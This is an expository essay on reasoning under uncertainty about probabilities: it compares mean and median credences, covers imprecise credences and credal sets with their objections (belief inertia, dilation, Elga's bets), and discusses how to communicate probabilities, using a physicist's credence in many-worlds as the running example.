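A distribution over probabilities can have a mean very far from its middle. titotal (2024), in *[Draft] The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, tells a story about a journalist who asks a cosmologist how likely it is that our universe is a simulation and that its creators will shut it down. The cosmologist says he has no idea. When the journalist presses him for numbers, he gives a 1% chance that the probability lies between 10^−100 and 10^−99, a 1% chance that it lies between 10^−99 and 10^−98, and so on up to the interval between 0.1 and 1.

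The median of this distribution is 10^−50, so the cosmologist thinks the true figure is as likely to be below that as above it. A few days later, a newspaper reports that he has predicted a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown.

The journalist has calculated the mean. If the cosmologist spreads his credence evenly within each slice on the same logarithmic scale, the average probability in the top slice is about 0.39. That slice contributes 0.01 × 0.39 = 0.0039 to the mean. Each slice below contributes a tenth as much as the one above it, so the total is

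0.0039 + 0.00039 + 0.000039 + … ≈ 0.0043

or about 1 in 230. The top 1% of the distribution provides 90% of the mean, and nearly all the rest comes from the next slice down.

#### Should he act on the mean?

titotal then gives the cosmologist five minutes to decide whether to switch on a strange machine. It is certain to prevent a shutdown if there are any simulators, but it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. If he goes by the mean, he should switch it on, because this reduces the risk of destruction from 1 in 230 to 1 in 1,000. titotal would refuse.

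The argument for using the mean is the same as for the coin from the gambler's basement. The cosmologist said there was a 1% chance that the risk was at least 10%, which makes the overall risk at least 0.01 × 0.10, or 1 in 1,000. If he finds the machine's risk alarming and the shutdown risk negligible, he probably doesn't believe the 1% figure he gave.

Relying on the median can also lead to terrible decisions. Suppose one of ten bottles contains a deadly poison and nobody knows which. The chance that a bottle would kill a drinker is 1 for the poisoned bottle and 0 for the others. The median of these ten chances is 0, but nobody should drink from one of the bottles. The median also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. If the cosmologist considered only whether a shutdown will happen, he would give 1 in 230 to "yes" and the rest to "no". His median would then be 0 instead of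 10^−50, though his mean would stay the same.

On the other side, titotal points out that the cosmologist gave his distribution only because someone forced him to put numbers on his ignorance. It would be strange if "I don't know" always turned into a risk worth acting on. Based on good evidence, titotal puts the risk of an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs at around one in a million this century. By the cosmologist's method, ghosts and psychic mind control might look more dangerous than asteroids because nobody has ruled them out.

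The lower limit of the distribution is also arbitrary. If the cosmologist had spread his credence evenly over 1,000 orders of magnitude instead of 100, the mean would have been about 1 in 2,300, and he should have left the machine alone. With only ten orders of magnitude, it would have been about 1 in 23. Probabilities of 10^−100 and 10^−1,000 are both effectively zero, so his decision shouldn't depend on which one he chose as the lower limit.

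This is a good objection to the cosmologist's distribution, but it doesn't show that he should use the median. Spreading his credence evenly over orders of magnitude commits him to a definite opinion about how likely the high risks are, even if he only meant to say "I don't know". He should ask whether he has any reason to give 1% credence to the risk being above 10%, and lower that figure if he doesn't. If he has considered it carefully and still believes it, he should use the mean for a decision he has to make now. If he had more than five minutes, the low resilience of his credence would be a reason to investigate before touching the machine.

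He might also refuse because he thinks it is worse to destroy the universe than to fail to save it. That moral reason would apply equally if he knew the risk of a shutdown was exactly 1 in 230, so it doesn't count against using the mean as his credence.

The difference between the median and the mean is small for the physicist's range. If she is unsure which figure the evidence supports, and spreads her credence evenly on a logarithmic scale from 3% to 30%, the median is about 9.5% and the mean about 11.7%. But suppose a more sceptical colleague spreads his credence in the same way from one in a million to 30%. His median is about 1 in 1,800, while his mean is about 2.4%, more than 40 times as high. If 2.4% seems far too high to him, he should give less credence to the top of his range.

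## Imprecise credences: a set of probabilities in place of one

On every reading of the physicist's range so far, she could still have a single credence of 0.10 in many-worlds. On a more radical reading, she has no single credence in it but an imprecise one, which philosophers represent with a set of probability functions instead of one.

They call this a credal set. Each function in it is a complete and coherent assignment of credences, like the table the physicist filled in for her six options. One function might give many-worlds 0.03 and divide the remaining 0.97 among her other options, while another gives it 0.30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which every member has precise opinions and the whole committee represents one person's beliefs.

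A claim's lower value is the bottom of the range of credences that members of the set assign it, and its upper value is the top. For many-worlds, these are 0.03 and 0.30. Each member's credences in a claim and its denial sum to 1, so the denial of many-worlds has a lower value of 0.70 and an upper value of 0.97.

If something holds for every member of the set, it is true of the person. If it holds for only some members, there is no definite fact about whether it is true of her. *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard 2013) gives the example of someday finding a four-leaf clover. Rinard is more confident that a fair coin will land heads, so every member gives the clover less than 0.5, but no exact number is Rinard's credence in finding one. Similarly, the physicist definitely thinks many-worlds is more likely to be false than true. But if she is about to draw a ball from an urn with 10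 red balls out of 100, there is no fact about whether she is more confident in many-worlds or in drawing red.

The range alone omits some of the information in the set. Suppose the credences for many-worlds range from 3% to 30%, and every probability function in the set assigns many-worlds twice the credence it assigns Bohmian mechanics. The range for Bohmian mechanics is then 1.5% to 15%. The two ranges overlap, but the physicist is definitely more confident in many-worlds.

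### How a set responds to evidence

When evidence arrives, Bayes' rule updates each probability function in the set, and the results form the new set. The table shows the results if every function has the same likelihood ratio between many-worlds and its denial.

| Likelihood ratio | Lowest member | Member at 10% | Highest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 8.5% | 25% | 56% |
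| 1,000 | 96.9% | 99.1% | 99.8% |

With a ratio of 3, the lowest member's odds go from 3 to 97 to 9 to 97, or about 8.5%, and the highest member's go from 3 to 7 to 9 to 7, or about 56%. The range is now wider in percentage points but just as wide in odds, because the highest member's odds are about 14 times the lowest member's in every row. Evidence of this kind moves the whole committee in the same direction, and the percentages come together only when they are all close to 0 or all close to 1.

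If the probability functions in the set assign different odds to many-worlds against Bohmian mechanics, no experiment can bring those odds closer together, because the two theories always give the same probability to any experimental result.

### Evidence too thin for a number

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues against imprecise credences, but first explains their appeal. If a biased coin has landed heads on 83% of thousands of tosses, people should be about 83% confident of heads on the next toss. They should be about 50% confident that the number of people born in 1984 was even, although they have hardly any evidence about it. But suppose a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. There are no relevant statistics and no obvious symmetries for judging whether the next object will be toothpaste,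 so a credence of 54% seems no better than 18% or 91%. A range, such as 10% to 80%, therefore seems appealing.

A much cleverer person with the same evidence seems to be in the same position, so the problem is not a lack of computing power. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, imagines someone asking for the probability that an Elizabethan play has exactly 16,633 words. Someone who knows a little about such plays might reply "What part of 'I don't have a clue' do you not understand?" even though they could suggest a range for the length.

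The physicist's evidence is similar in one respect. She knows that many-worlds adds nothing to the Schrödinger equation and has trouble with the Born rule, but she has no statistics for deciding how much weight to give either consideration.

A set can also distinguish two cases in which a single probability for heads would be 0.5. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has a credence of exactly 0.5, while a wide range can represent the opinion of someone who knows nothing about the coin's bias. Defenders of precise credences reply that resilience already captures this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but points out that resilience doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the fair coin.

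#### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described four bets that make this preference easier to study. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each bet pays $100 if a marble drawn at random has the right color.

| Winning colors | Expected value of the bet |
|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 |
| Blue | $0 to $66.67 |
| Red or yellow | $33.33 to $100 |
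| Blue or yellow | $66.67 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both choices if people maximize their expected winnings. The first choice requires a higher credence in red than in blue. The second requires

credence in red + credence in yellow < credence in blue + credence in yellow

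which means a lower credence in red than in blue.

A credal set can explain both choices. Someone who dislikes unknown odds might judge each bet by its lowest expected value. She then prefers red to blue, because $33.33 is more than $0, and "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow", because $66.67 is more than $33.33.

Another possible explanation is that people suspect whoever offers a bet has an advantage, so they avoid bets where someone could have rigged the proportion. Some experiments also suggest that the pattern is less common than most researchers had thought. And people's choosing this way doesn't prove that they are right to, so Ellsberg's urn is better evidence that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones than that rationality requires them to.

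#### Being unable to compare

Imagine again that an oracle will reveal whether many-worlds is true. The physicist can choose a ticket that pays $100 if it is, or one that pays $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 10 of them red. With a precise credence of 0.10, she should consider the tickets equally good, and an eleventh red ball should make her prefer the urn. If her credence is imprecise, she may still be undecided with 11 red balls, or even with 20.

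The philosopher Mark Kaplan calls these attitudes indifference and indecision. An indifferent person has judged two options equally good, while an undecided person has made no such judgment, so a small improvement to one option needn't make them prefer it.

Hesitation alone doesn't show that someone's credence is imprecise, because she might have a precise credence that she finds hard to identify. Isaac Levi accuses Bayesians of confusing these two situations. Ordinary Bayesian ideals allow for precise credences that are hard to measure, but they conflict with the claim that a person's judgment ought to be indeterminate. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, compares the first case to weighing a marble on a poor scale and the second to weighing a cloud. Even a perfect scale would give an imprecise result for the cloud, which has no exact boundary.

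#### Permitted or required?

Defenders of imprecise credences claim at least that a perfectly rational person may have one, and Elga attacks this claim. Levi, Kaplan, James Joyce and Peter Walley go further and hold that some evidence makes a precise credence unreasonable. Kaplan says that people who choose a number in such cases are "not giving evidence its due".

Lyon shows the difference with an urn of 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the rest are red or blue in an unknown proportion. Everyone agrees the credence in drawing black should be 0.3. Some philosophers say people may choose any credence in drawing blue from 0 to 0.7. Others consider such a choice arbitrary and say the credence should be the entire range.

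The stronger claim depends on the principle that a credence should match the evidence, so that vague evidence requires a vague credence. Lyon finds this principle very plausible and assumes it, but knows of no argument for or against it. Miriam Schoenfield thinks that evidence always supports a precise credence, although people with limited minds needn't work out what it is. Without a better argument for the matching principle, the case that imprecise credences are permitted is much stronger than the case that they are required. The physicist may reasonably decline to pick a number between 8% and 12%, but this doesn't show that a colleague who says 10% is mistaken.

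### Ranges that reach 0 or 1

If people should rule out only the credences that their evidence rules out, it seems that someone with no evidence about a claim should have a credence range from 0 to 1. Joyce, Kaplan and Walley have each defended some version of this view. Rinard gives two arguments against it.

The first example involves two urns. One contains only green marbles, and nobody knows anything about the colors in the other. A person should be more confident of drawing green from the all-green urn than from the mystery urn, so every probability function in her set must assign green a higher probability for the all-green urn. None of them can then assign green a probability of 1 for the mystery urn, so her range for that draw cannot include 1.

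Excluding 0 and 1 from the range doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a third urn has a million marbles, all green except one. A person should also be more confident of drawing green from this urn than from the mystery urn. Every member of the set must therefore assign a probability below 0.999999 to drawing green from the mystery urn, but if the range includes every number between 0 and 1, some members assign a higher one.

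#### Belief inertia

The second argument is that a person with the widest range can't learn. Suppose the marbles in an urn are either all green or one-tenth green. Each green draw, with the marble put back afterward, has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of "all green", so ten green draws in a row give a ratio of 10 billion.

| Member's starting credence in "all green" | After ten green draws |
|---|---|
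| 0 | 0 |
| 10^−20 | about 10^−10 |
| 10^−10 | about 0.50 |
| 0.01 | about 0.99999999 |
| 1 | 1 |

Every member who starts between 0 and 1 becomes more confident. But for any credence in between, some member started low enough to have only just reached it, so the committee's credences still cover the whole range from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Rinard observes that even four billion green draws would not narrow the range. Excluding credences of exactly 0 and 1 doesn't solve the problem, because some members would still start as close to 0 as one likes.

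If only one end of a range is at 0% or 100%, evidence can move the other end but not that one. If the physicist's range for many-worlds were 0% to 30%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would change it to 0% to 56%, and a ratio of a million would change it to 0% to 99.9998%. The lower end stays at 0% because a credence of 0 can never rise.

Walley accepts the result. He thinks total ignorance is a trivial state from which people shouldn't expect to learn much, and that a range stopping slightly short of 0 and 1 behaves sensibly. In the urn example, if a person's range starts at 0.01 to 0.99, ten green draws raise all of it above 0.9999999. Rinard concludes that the widest range is never a reasonable opinion. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) also argues that inertia isn't a problem for a large class of imprecise credences.

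Another reply is to change the updating rule so that it drops members that gave the evidence a very low probability. Suppose the rule drops any member that gave the ten green draws less than a thousandth of the highest probability any member gave them. Only members that started at about 0.001 or higher remain, and the lower end of the range jumps from 0 to about 0.9999999. The difficulty is that somebody has to choose the cut-off.

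Inertia matters a great deal for spontaneous collapse, which experiments can test, but less for the choice between many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics, where observations can't change the odds even for a physicist with precise credences.

### Learning that widens a range

Evidence can also turn a precise credence into a wide range, an effect philosophers call dilation. The following example adapts Roger White's coin example to the many-worlds interpretation.

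The oracle writes the right answer to "Is many-worlds true?", either "true" or "false", on the heads side of a fair coin and the wrong answer on the tails side. She paints over the heads and tails markings so that nobody else can tell which side is which. Then she tosses the coin, and it lands with "true" on top. How confident should the physicist be that it landed heads?

Consider a member whose credence in many-worlds is p. There are two ways for "true" to end up on top. Either many-worlds is true and the coin landed heads, or many-worlds is false and it landed tails. The member's credence that "true" would be on top was therefore

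p × 0.5 + (1 − p) × 0.5 = 0.5

Only the first of the two ways involves heads, so the member's credence in heads is now (p × 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = p.

| Opinion about many-worlds | Heads, before looking | Heads, after seeing "true" | Heads, after seeing "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 3% to 30% | 50% | 3% to 30% | 70% to 97% |
| 0% to 100% | 50% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

The last row is White's own case. He finds it absurd that someone should lose her confidence that a fair coin is fair by looking at a word she knows nothing about. She also knows before she looks that her range will be 0% to 100% whichever word she sees, so he argues that it should already be that wide.

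Part of the explanation is in the first row, where even a precise physicist changes her credence in heads after seeing the word. She thinks many-worlds is probably false, so a coin showing "true" probably landed tails. The word would be irrelevant only to someone with a credence of exactly 0.5 in many-worlds. An imprecise physicist is in the same position as a group of physicists with different credences, who would all give heads 50% before looking and disagree afterwards, without any of them having made a mistake.

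Even in the last row, her opinions after "true" differ from those after "false", which the set shows but the range doesn't. Every member of the set gives heads the same credence as many-worlds after "true", and the same credence as the denial of many-worlds after "false".

This answers the charge of absurdity fairly well, but a practical problem remains. Suppose a ticket costs $40 and pays $100 if the coin landed heads. Before looking, a person with the widest range values the ticket at $50 and would buy it. After she sees either word, the ticket's lowest expected value is $0, so she will refuse it if she judges bets by their lowest expected value. By the standards she holds before looking, she would do better not to look, even though looking is free. A person with precise credences who cares only about the outcome never has such a reason to avoid free information.

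The physicist whose credence in many-worlds ranges from 3% to 30% doesn't have this problem in this case. She buys the ticket if she sees "false", because it is then worth at least $70, and refuses it if she sees "true", because it is then worth at most $30. On every probability in her set, her expected gain from looking first is at least $15, compared with $10 from buying the ticket without looking. She would refuse the ticket after either word only if her range for many-worlds extended below 40% and above 60%.

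Dilation also shows that the width of a range doesn't measure how little evidence someone has. The credence in heads was precise at first because the coin was fair, and it widened when more evidence arrived. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can likewise leave a person with a lot of evidence and a wide range.

### Elga's argument about choice

Elga argues that imprecise credences are irrational because there is no acceptable rule for how people should act on them. His argument uses two bets offered one after the other, and it works for any imprecise credence if the stakes are chosen to fit it. These stakes suit the physicist, with the oracle settling the bets.

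| | If many-worlds is true | If many-worlds is false | Expected value at 3% | Expected value at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $80 | win $20 | +$17 | −$10 |
| Bet B | win $90 | lose $10 | −$7 | +$20 |
| Both | win $10 | win $10 | +$10 | +$10 |

She knows about both bets from the start, cares only about money, and won't change her mind about many-worlds between the two offers. A person with a precise credence always accepts at least one bet, because Bet A is worth taking at any credence below 0.20, Bet B is worth taking at any credence above 0.10, and every credence is in at least one of these ranges.

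The physicist's committee disagrees about each bet, so it seems she may refuse the first and then the second. But if she refuses both, she gets nothing when she could have had $10 for certain. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this, and he examines three kinds of rule for acting on an imprecise credence.

Permissive rules let people refuse a bet whenever it has an expected gain under some probabilities in their set and an expected loss under others, so the physicist may refuse both bets. Several of the best-known rules for imprecise credences allow this, including Levi's and Walley's. Levi accepts the consequence and says a person needn't use the same probability from the set in both decisions.

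Strict rules tell people to bet as if they had some precise credence, such as the midpoint of their range. The midpoint of a range from 3% to 30% is 16.5%, so a ticket that pays $100 if many-worlds is true would be worth $16.50. But if the evidence is too vague to support a credence of exactly 16.5%, it is hard to see how it could support a price of exactly $16.50.

Other rules connect the two decisions. Under one such rule, refusing Bet A narrows the physicist's range to between 20% and 30%, so that she then accepts Bet B. Elga objects that her own choice would be changing her opinion about physics without giving her any new evidence about it. Under another, refusing Bet A commits her to a plan to accept Bet B. Elga replies that when she considers Bet B, she faces the same possible gains and losses as someone who was never offered Bet A, so her earlier refusal shouldn't matter if she cares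 only about money.

Critics have found a gap in the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jake Chandler and, separately, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich pointed out that one kind of rule for imprecise credences does forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reply that this kind of rule leads to strange choices in other cases. They think it is acceptable for a rule to permit refusing both bets.

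The physicist has a simple reason not to refuse both, since every member of her committee prefers accepting both to accepting neither. The remaining dispute is whether she should still consider this after refusing one. It seems reasonable that she should, because people often consider how a choice fits with what they have already done, though Elga would say this adds something to their values.

Imprecise credences may be rational even if every rule for making decisions with them has some defect. People are sometimes unable to rank two careers, and a series of choices between options they can't rank may leave them worse off than they needed to be. Few would conclude that everyone must be able to rank all careers precisely.

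Another unsolved problem is how to measure the accuracy of imprecise credences. Under the Brier score, someone with a precise credence expects the best score only by reporting it honestly. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no score that assigns a single number can give the same strict incentive for imprecise credences. Researchers have not yet agreed on a replacement, so it is less clear than with precise credences what makes one better than another.

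### The agnostic's range

Bas van Fraassen, whose constructive empiricism allows scientists to accept a theory without believing it, proposed representing agnosticism by a range of credences that starts at 0. For a theory about unobservable things, the range goes up to the probability that all its claims about what people can observe are true.

The upper end of the range comes from coherence. A theory entails its own observable content, so a coherent credence in the theory can't be higher than the credence in that content. If the physicist uses her minimum credence of 0.40 for the observable content of many-worlds, an agnostic's range for the theory is 0 to 0.40. Bohmian mechanics makes the same predictions, so its range is the same, but no single probability function in the set can give 0.40 to both theories because they are incompatible.

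Successful predictions widen this range. The upper end rises as the theory's observable content becomes more probable, but the agnostic can keep the lower end at 0 however many predictions succeed. If experiments eliminated everything except many-worlds and the theories that match its predictions, the range would become 0 to 1. Belief inertia therefore appeals to someone who thinks evidence never obliges people to believe in unobservable things.

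Hájek (1998), in *Agnosticism meets bayesianism*, disputes van Fraassen's claim that all agnostics should have a range of this kind. Monton (1998), in *Bayesian agnosticism and constructive empiricism*, also argues that the proposal is inadequate. One difficulty is that it treats a claim and its denial differently. If the range for many-worlds is 0 to 0.40, the range for its denial is 0.60 to 1, which doesn't start at 0. Someone could then be agnostic about whether many-worlds is true without being agnostic about whether it is false, which makes little sense.

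There is still a reason to think that suspending judgment sometimes requires a range that reaches 0 or 1. *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts* (del Rio 2022) uses the urn with an unknown number of red and blue marbles. Suppose someone's range for "all the marbles are blue" never goes below 0.0001. If the marbles are independent under one of the probability functions in her set, each with a 0.5 probability of being blue, the urn can't hold more than 13 marbles, because 0.5^14 is about 0.00006. To suspend judgment however many marbles there are, she needs a range with no positive lower limit.

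But del Rio thinks that such ranges cause another problem. Suppose a person believes one claim with a credence of 0.95 and suspends judgment on another with a range that reaches 1. Some probability function in her set then gives the second claim a higher probability than the first, so she isn't definitely more confident in the claim she believes than in the one she suspends judgment on.

#### Is it dogmatic?

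Pascal argued that if there is any positive probability that God exists, the infinite reward for believing makes belief the best choice. Hájek (2000), in *Objecting vaguely to Pascal's wager*, replies that a person's vague opinion may include a probability of 0, for which Pascal's calculation fails. Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, calls it dogmatic to have a range that includes 0.

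Duncan doesn't believe in God but can imagine experiences that would change his mind, such as hearing a booming voice from the sky and then seeing a sea part in front of many witnesses. If a person's credence that God exists ranged from 0 to 0.3, the lower end would still be 0 after she saw this. She would also refuse to pay a penny for a ticket worth $100 million if God exists. Hájek says that such a range might just describe what someone is prepared to say or bet. Duncan answers that people can have such attitudes without being rational.

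The charge is convincing for any claim that observations could strongly support, including spontaneous collapse, but weaker for many-worlds. Someone who says that no observation will ever favor many-worlds over Bohmian mechanics isn't ignoring possible evidence, because there is none. But an argument might persuade her, and if her lower value is 0, updating by Bayes' rule can never raise it, however good the argument is. A small positive lower value would avoid this problem and leave her almost as uncommitted.

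### Best guesses and vague edges

The physicist said "maybe 10%" as well as "between 3% and 30%", and people argued again in 2025 about whether such a best guess is simply her credence. Defenders of imprecision say that she can always name a number if she has to, but that this doesn't make it her credence. To arrive at exactly 10%, she would have to give exact weights to simplicity, fit with other theories and expert opinion, and make up any weights that her evidence and principles don't supply.

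Critics answer that the ends of a range are as arbitrary as a single number. If nothing supports 10% over 11%, nothing supports a lower end of 3% over 2.9%. They also say that an unavoidable decision has to rest on some best guess. Defenders of ranges reply that a forced choice needn't reveal a belief. They add that people who claim precise credences lead to better decisions usually judge those decisions by precise probabilities, which assumes the point at issue.

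The hospital example supports both sides. With $400 at stake if many-worlds is true, the physicist should pay $50 for the quantum random-number generator only if her credence is above 12.5%, so she should buy it at 13% but not at 10%. If her evidence can't distinguish 10% from 13%, it doesn't seem to justify a definite instruction not to use the generator. But a range of 3% to 30% makes the generator worth anything from $12 to $120, and she still has to decide whether to buy it.

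*Representing Vague Opinion* (McKaughan and Drake 2012) objects that a range has sharp edges and treats every value inside it alike. A fisherman who says a big catch is "about three times as likely as not" may have an opinion that spreads from 60% to 90%, but he sees no sudden break between 60% and 59%. He also favors 75% over 65%, which the range doesn't show. Nor does the physicist's range show her "maybe 10%", since it too treats all its values alike.

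Lyon's solution is to use a precise credence and a credal set together, as two imperfect models of one vague opinion. The precise credence gives the opinion's center, and the set gives its spread. Lyon also reports evidence that asking people for both can make a group's combined estimates more accurate. This is a good reason to collect both, though it doesn't settle which should guide a decision.

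Rinard solves the problem of sharp edges by giving the range a weaker meaning. On the usual reading, 3% to 30% means that every number outside the range is definitely not the physicist's credence, and that for every number inside it, there is no fact of the matter about whether it is. Rinard keeps only the first claim. Both 3% to 30% and the less specific 1% to 50% can then correctly describe the same opinion, and neither has to mark an exact boundary.

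People may be unsure which set of probabilities fits their evidence, so one could use a set of such sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats whether to do so as a practical question, like whether to include the moon's gravity in a calculation, which matters for the tides but not for a cannonball. For the physicist, a single set with approximate boundaries is probably detailed enough.

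### Which ranges survive

The range from 0 to 1 is a poor response to ignorance about any claim that evidence could bear on. A range that starts at 0 has the same defect at its lower end. It is defensible, if at all, only for theories that no observation could favor over their rivals. Ranges that stay away from 0 and 1 avoid belief inertia, and the objections based on dilation and choice don't show that these ranges are irrational.

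But there must also be a reason for including each probability in the range. The physicist could start from odds of 1 to 9 for many-worlds, or 10%. Suppose she thinks its simplicity could justify multiplying those odds by anything from 1 (no weight) to 3.9, and its trouble with the Born rule could justify dividing them by anything from 1 (harmless) to 3.6. The most favorable combination gives odds of about 3 to 7, or 30%, and the least favorable gives about 3 to 97, or 3%. Each probability in her set then comes from a way of weighing these considerations that she isn't prepared to reject.

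A colleague can challenge her starting odds or ask why she rejects a factor of 10. If she can't answer, she should widen the range. If an argument persuades her that simplicity deserves some weight, she can drop the members that gave it none, which narrows her range without an experiment.

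## Reporting and defending the stance

Whether the physicist has one credence in many-worlds or a set of them, she has to report her view to other people. If a journalist asks her how likely many-worlds is, she could give any of these answers.

| Answer | What the journalist still doesn't know |
|---|---|
| "10%" | How easily she would change her mind |
| "Roughly 10%" | Whether "roughly" allows for 5% or for 30% |
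| "It's unlikely" | Whether she means 2% or 40% |
| "Between 3% and 30%" | What the range means, and whether she favors any part of it |
| "10%, but a year's study could move me to 3% or 30%" | Why she starts at 10% |
| "Unlikely (low confidence)" | Where she is between 0% and 33% |

The last answer follows the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The IPCC uses one scale for how probable a claim is and another for how good the evidence behind that judgment is.

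### How people read "unlikely"

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the Bay of Pigs invasion had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but they told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success" (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*). The officer responsible thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favorable.

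Some organizations publish glossaries to prevent such misunderstandings. The IPCC's glossary defines "unlikely" as a probability below 33% and "very likely" as one above 90%. But readers tend to put "very likely" at only 65% to 75%, according to Saraga, in *Communicating uncertainty*. Printing the numbers in brackets after the words helps, but it raised agreement with the IPCC's definitions only from 28% to 54%, as Dhami and Mandel report in their review, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (2022). Professionals also disagree about what these words mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less.

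Words can also suggest things unrelated to probability. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), ran eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 802 people in the UK each read one of four versions of an IPCC projection and estimated how many of 100 scientists would agree with it.

| Version | Average estimate |
|---|---|
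| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3 °C | 42 |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 |

People often say "unlikely" when contradicting someone, which may explain the result. In another of the experiments, people translated "unlikely" as 19% on average and "a small probability" as 15%. Yet 53% of those who read "unlikely" thought the speaker disagreed with other scientists, compared with 26% of those who read "a small probability". The effect was weaker for some projections and disappeared for others, such as changes in winter rainfall.

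If the physicist calls many-worlds unlikely, some listeners may therefore think she is taking sides in a quarrel. Numbers have a slant too. Of those who read "10–33%", 79% said it drew their attention to the possibility that the event would happen, compared with 34% for "unlikely". But a number at least tells people how probable she thinks many-worlds is. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found in an experiment with 1,202 people that numbers, with or without words, conveyed the intended probability better than words alone.

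### A precise number with its resilience

People often round their estimates out of modesty. Someone whose offhand estimate of the chance of famine in South Sudan this year is 12% may say "10%" or "pretty unlikely" to avoid seeming to claim accuracy to the nearest percent. Gregory Lewis, in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, thinks this is a mistake, because rounding discards information and doesn't tell anyone how unsure the speaker is.

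Lewis recommends giving the unrounded number and its resilience, meaning how far the speaker expects it to move. The speaker might say "12%, but if I spent another five hours on this I'd expect to move by 6 points". Or she could compare herself with better judges by saying she is 95% confident that the typical estimate of highly skilled forecasters would be between 0% and 45%. Lewis thinks these forms suit questions where nobody expects to learn a true value. The physicist's question is one of these, but only the first form helps her much, because nobody knows who the better judges of quantum interpretations are.

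Small rounding errors can matter when a number goes into a calculation. In the hospital example, the physicist should buy the quantum random-number generator at a credence of 13% but not at 10%, so rounding 13% down to 10% would change her decision. Lewis argues that this sensitivity is a reason to improve the guess rather than to dismiss the decision, and that if she can't improve it, she should still use the unrounded figure. He is right, although rounding would cost her only $2 in expectation, because the generator costs $50 and would be worth $52 to her at 13%.

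#### What rounding costs forecasters

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are rounded, using data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal categories, moved each forecast to the middle of its category, and calculated how much the Brier penalty rose. Seven categories correspond roughly to a glossary of probability words, three to "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and two to phrases such as "we judge that".

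The third column applies the same procedure to the physicist. Her credence is 0.10, so she expects a penalty of 0.09 if she reports it exactly. If she rounds it, the expected penalty rises by the square of the rounding error.

| Categories | What 10% becomes | Rise the physicist expects | Average rise, all forecasters | Average rise, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 7% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 40% |
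| Three | 17% | 4.9% | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two | 25% | 25% | 31.4% | 562% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of participants each year. A few questions inflate their average losses, but even their median losses were 10%, 55% and 142%. They lose more partly because a good forecaster can often give a probability close to 0 or 1 and expect a tiny penalty. For example, moving a forecast from 1% to 7% raises the expected penalty by 38%.

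People can therefore distinguish more levels of probability than the usual words allow, but not a hundred. By a deliberately cautious test, the average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 categories. Lewis objects that finer rounding may still cause losses too small to detect. That is a fair statistical point, but it also means that any benefit from the last digit is small.

The evidence for precision is weaker for forecasts between 0% and 14%, the range that includes the physicist's 10%. Rounding these forecasts to the middle of the category worsened the average score of all forecasters by 3.4% but slightly improved the median. Under a different score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved the average as well. Many ordinary forecasters were probably overconfident at the extremes.

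#### Do these data apply to many-worlds?

Every question in the tournament had an answer that judges could later record, and people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues limit their conclusions to forecasting. They suspect that people can make finer distinctions about present facts than about future events, because the future adds uncertainty, but they had no data to test this.

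The data count against the claim that any probability without a statistical model behind it is too arbitrary to be worth stating as a number. But precision helped because the forecasts contained information about what would happen. The forum post *precision of sets of forecasts* points out that rounding improves the score of a forecaster who does worse than chance. Nobody knows whether physicists do better than chance at judging interpretations that make the same predictions. In the tournament, people who had answered more questions or taken an hour of training could use more categories, but nobody can get that kind of practice with quantum interpretations.

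Even without such data, the physicist expects the best Brier score from reporting her actual credence, so she shouldn't report 10% as 17% just because a scale has only three steps. But one significant figure is enough for almost any purpose, so she doesn't need to agonize over whether her credence is 10% or 11%.

#### Does an exact figure imply expertise?

Critics of Lewis's proposal worry that listeners will take an exact figure as a sign of expertise, whatever else the speaker says. Some evidence supports this. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes a study in which 187 students rated people who gave answers such as "2,611 miles" as more confident than people who said "2,600 miles". In a second part, 163 people playing a price-guessing game preferred advisers who said "$63" to those who said "$60".

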